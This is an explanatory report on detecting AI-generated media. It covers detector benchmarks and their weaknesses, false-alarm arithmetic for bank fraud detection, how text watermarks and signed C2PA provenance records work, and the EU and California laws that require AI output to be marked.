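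Image detectors have similar trouble. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, found that existing detectors were less accurate on pictures from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, two recent image generators. These pictures have weaker low-level traces, and many are fake receipts, documents or screenshots, which have little of the natural texture that older detectors rely on. A detector that works on one current generator may also fail on another. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), one detector recognised 95.14% of synthetic scientific figures from a GPT model but only 11.58% of those from Nano Banana.

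Laboratory tests can also overstate accuracy on the files people share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected videos, audio and images from 88 websites in 52 languages. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy, and they remained less accurate than human forensic analysts. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the results were well below the vendors' marketing claims. These figures all come from one collection of fakes from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the commercial products of late 2026.

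*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent progress in detection comes from shortcuts. If all the fakes in a test have been compressed differently from the real images, a detector can score well by recognising the compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a widely used collection of millions of images.

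Some newer methods generalise much better. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes PROBE, which varies the output of a single diffusion model to find images that expose a detector's weaknesses. The resulting detector outperformed its competitors across seven benchmarks and averaged 93.8% on generators that aren't diffusion models. GenImage was one of those benchmarks, but the detector also did well on images collected online. This is good evidence that different generators still share some traces, but not that the next generation will share them.

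Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026), in *ExposeAnyone*, avoid generator traces altogether. Their system first learns from real videos how faces generally move during speech, and then how one particular person's face moves. To check a video, it adds noise to the measured facial movements and tries to remove it again, once with the knowledge of that person and once without. The score is

A = (error with personal knowledge) / (error without it).

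Personal knowledge should help if the video is real, and A should then be low. This knowledge should help less, or even hurt, if someone else's movements drive the face.

On videos from OpenAI's Sora 2, ten earlier methods had average AUCs between 27% and 71%, while this one averaged 94.44%. The test was small, with 12 real and 12 fake videos for each of three people. For one of them, the AUC was only 84.72%. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics reported the average as the share of manipulated videos correctly identified, "almost 95%", but AUC doesn't measure that share.

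The method could suit politicians and executives, because about a minute of genuine footage is enough to personalise it. It can't check a stranger without such footage. It is also too slow for a live video call, since an eight-second clip takes 25 seconds to analyse, not counting the time needed to extract the facial movements.

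## What does he recommend, and how do watermarks and provenance compare?

Frank and his co-authors recommend more research on automatic detection, harder tests for detectors, and regulation based on evidence about how people respond to synthetic media. They don't propose watermarks or provenance metadata, the two main alternatives to detection. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator's developer puts into its output, and provenance metadata is a signed record of where a file came from. Both can be far more reliable than a detector, but only when the maker of the media cooperates, so they do little to stop a determined fraudster.

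### What the papers recommend

Frank and Schönherr want developers to report how well their detectors work with background noise, room echo and audio re-recorded from a loudspeaker. They also want detectors tested against deliberate attacks, because other researchers had already fooled detectors of fake images. In their supplement, they note that researchers who defend machine-learning systems now expect to test them against attackers who know exactly how the defence works.

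In the human study, traits that helped people recognise fakes often made them worse at recognising real media. Frank and colleagues took this as a reason for more research on automatic detection. But they also concluded that perfect technical detection "seems unattainable", and that researchers should study "how to live with" generative AI instead of how to avoid it.

These positions are compatible if an imperfect detector is still useful, as spam filters are despite their mistakes. More research can lower a detector's error rate, while banks, courts and legislators plan for the errors that remain.

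The study didn't test any detectors, so the remark about perfect detection is a judgement and not one of its results. There is a theoretical argument for it, though. On a test with equal numbers of real and synthetic items, no detector can have an accuracy above

(1 + D) / 2,

where D measures how much real and synthetic media differ statistically. D is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if a generator reproduces real media perfectly. At D = 0.1, even the best possible detector would be right only 55% of the time. Retraining still improves detectors, so they haven't reached this limit on most generators.

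Frank and colleagues want future studies to include context, because people may judge the same picture differently in a news article, a social media post and an advertisement. Their own participants saw each item in isolation. They cite an experiment with a political deepfake in which more reflective people were better at noticing implausible content but no better at noticing artifacts. Context may therefore help people spot a fake even when it has no artifacts. Schönherr similarly suggested to Koltermann that automated fact-checking could support people's judgement.

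The team also asks which uses of generative AI people accept, giving news articles, therapy chatbots and summaries of product reviews as examples. They want policymakers to regulate early, using scientific evidence, so that the law limits harm without blocking useful applications. This advice is sensible, but the study doesn't propose a specific rule, and its data on whether people can recognise synthetic media can't show which uses they would accept.

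### Why false alarms limit detectors

The best neural network in WaveFake had an average equal error rate of 0.04. Suppose a bank runs a detector with this error rate on 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a synthetic voice. The detector catches 96 of the fakes. It also flags 4% of the 99,900 real calls, or 3,996. Only about 2% of its alarms (96 of 4,092) are correct.

In general,

share of alarms that are correct = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f),

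where p is the share of calls that are fake, h is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of real calls that it flags. When fakes are rare, f matters much more than h. A detector that caught all 100 fakes but still flagged 4% of real calls would also be right in only about 2% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, with 96 fakes caught, f would have to fall from 4% to about 0.1%.

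The result would probably be worse in practice. Researchers can set the threshold for each test set because they know the right answers, but a bank has to choose its threshold in advance.

A bank can't block payments based on alarms that are wrong 98% of the time, but it can make a larger share of them correct by checking only risky calls. If 2,000 of the 100,000 callers ask for a payment to a new account, and all 100 fakes are among them, the detector raises 96 correct alarms and 76 false ones, so 56% are correct.

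But the bank could skip the detector and call all 2,000 customers back on the number it has on file. This takes about half as many calls as following up the original 4,092 alarms, and it can expose the four fakes the detector missed. A call-back checks whether the customer made the request, so better synthetic voices don't make it less effective. It fails if the fraudster controls the customer's phone or if staff ring a number the caller gave them. Companies can do the same when an executive phones to demand an urgent transfer.

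A second detector would help less, because detectors trained on similar recordings are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and both may miss fakes from a new generator. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag only about 160 of the real calls.

Platforms have a harder problem, because they usually can't phone the person who appears in an anonymous video. If a platform labels every video flagged by a detector as fake, it will mislabel many real ones and help people who want to deny genuine evidence. It would do better to use the detector's score to decide which videos human reviewers should see first.

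Specialists seem to want this kind of help. *Multimodale Deepfake-Erkennung in der Praxis* (Jarvers, Bezzaoui and Fegert, 2026) reports interviews with 15 German-speaking professionals from government, journalism, industry, security agencies and civil society. The interviewees rejected plain real-or-fake verdicts and asked for probabilities with reasons. They also said that crude manipulations are still more common in their work than sophisticated deepfakes. One example is a real video with a misleading caption, which a detector of synthetic media can't catch.

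### How a watermark works

Detectors look for artifacts that a generator leaves by accident, while a watermark is an artifact that the developer adds on purpose. The watermark can therefore remain detectable even when the output otherwise looks exactly like real media.

Text gives the simplest example. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. One common watermarking method works as follows:

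1. Before each choice, a program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two random halves, "green" and "red".
2. It slightly raises the probability of every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. Later, anyone with the key can recreate the same lists for a suspicious text and count its green tokens.

A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half the time. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test score is

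z = (2G − T) / √T,

which is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds T/2. A text with 130 green tokens out of 200 scores 4.2, and chance alone would produce so many in fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts. If the text has only 40 tokens and 26 are green, the share is still 65%, but the score is 1.9, and chance would produce this result about once in 25 texts. Short texts therefore can't carry a reliable mark of this kind.

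The same idea works for images and sound. A program can add a faint pattern, determined by the key, that makes some pixels one brightness level lighter and others one level darker. To test for it, the program multiplies each pixel by the pattern's value there, +1 or −1, and averages the results. In a picture with a million pixels whose brightness varies by about 50 levels, the random error in this average is about 50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05. The mark raises the average by 1, which is 20 standard deviations, although nobody can see the mark. Many current systems instead use two neural networks, one trained to add the mark and the other to read it after compression or cropping.

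The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the threshold. At z = 4, about 3 of 99,900 unmarked items would trigger an alarm, compared with 3,996 for the voice detector. This assumes that unmarked material behaves like a series of coin flips, which very repetitive text doesn't. Better generators don't raise the rate, because it depends on the key and the unmarked material.

The watermark test's weakness is that it can miss fakes. Heavy editing can erase a mark, people who run an open model on their own computers may be able to switch the marking off, and a fraudster can choose a generator that never had a watermark. The test might then miss all 96 fakes that the voice detector caught.

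### How a signed provenance record works

Provenance metadata can describe real media as well as synthetic media. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or generator makes a record in these steps:

1. It writes down facts about the file, such as when and how it was made and whether AI was involved.
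2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a private key, and adds a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
4. If someone later edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The hashes don't match if the content has changed since the last signature. The software then verifies the signature with the matching public key and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its trusted list.

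A valid provenance record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the content and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the signed facts are true, because a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. Anyone can also remove the record, and can do so accidentally by taking a screenshot or uploading the file to a website that strips metadata.

### Comparing the three

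| | Detector | Watermark | Signed provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation does it need? | Nobody's | The generator's developer, and whoever holds the key for testing | The maker of the camera or software, and every website that passes the file on |
| Does it survive re-encoding or a phone line? | Sometimes, but accuracy can fall sharply | Often, if the developer designed it for such changes | No: re-encoding breaks the hash unless the software signs again, and a phone call carries no file |
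| What does it prove if nothing is found? | Little, because the generator may be new | Only that no known mark is readable | Almost nothing, because most files have no record |
| Who can deceive it? | Anyone whose generator leaves unfamiliar traces | Anyone who removes the mark, or who learns to add it to real media | Anyone who steals a trusted key or gets a trusted device to sign something misleading |
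| How does it age? | Badly, as generators change | Well against better generators, less well against new ways of removing marks | Well, if the keys stay secret and the software stays up to date |

Only a detector can examine a file from someone who refuses to cooperate, as is normal in fraud. A watermark is more useful for the large volume of synthetic media that people post without hiding its origin. A provenance record suits newspapers, courts and public officials who want to show that a recording is theirs. It can also expose a false caption on a real photograph, if it shows that the picture is years old.

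None of the three is secure against a skilled opponent. In *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes*, a 2025 study for the German parliament, Madeira and Albrecht point out that malicious actors can manipulate or bypass watermarks and digital signatures too. Jarvers and colleagues are building a prototype that combines several detectors with a watermark check and an analysis of context. Combining the methods makes sense because they fail for different reasons.

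Jarvers and colleagues cite research in which provenance records reduced trust in authentic media. One plausible explanation is that people who learn to look for a record become suspicious of real pictures without one. Their review of earlier work also finds that labels can help people distinguish synthetic from human-made media, but don't consistently change how credible people find it or whether they intend to share it.

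### Marking laws in Europe and California

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the European Union now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make sure others can detect that they are synthetic. Source code and very short strings of characters are exempt. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that what is required also depends on cost and the state of the art.

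From 2 August 2026, those who use the systems have a separate duty to clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* limit the text rule to publications without human review or editorial control.

The marking duty started on the same day for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

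The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains, but companies that sign it take on more specific duties than the law contains. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that, according to the code, no single method is reliable enough, and most cases require at least two. Signatories must add an invisible watermark and, where the format allows it, signed, time-stamped metadata. Free-form text can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark, which is consistent with watermarks being statistically harder to detect in short texts.

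Combining watermarks with provenance metadata covers some of their weaknesses, since a watermark may survive when a website strips the metadata. Companies can also keep a log or fingerprint of everything their systems generate and compare suspicious files with it. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes this as an optional addition that needs a registry database.

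California has a similar law, the AI Transparency Act of 2024. A 2025 amendment postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a file. From 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users any available provenance data. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer a hidden disclosure of origin.

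Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that by late August 2026 Anthropic had explained how it would mark text from its model Claude. Uuk added that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Anthropic's announcement shows that it intends to comply, but not how often its marks survive ordinary use. The European deadline for older systems passed only in early December, so there is not yet good evidence on compliance.

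The EU has also begun to ban particular uses, which is closer to the question Frank and colleagues raised about which applications are acceptable. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover. Such rules are easier to enforce against a company that sells a product in Europe than against an anonymous user. Madeira and Albrecht note that people often make and publish deepfakes from abroad, and that victims describe authorities as reluctant to prosecute.
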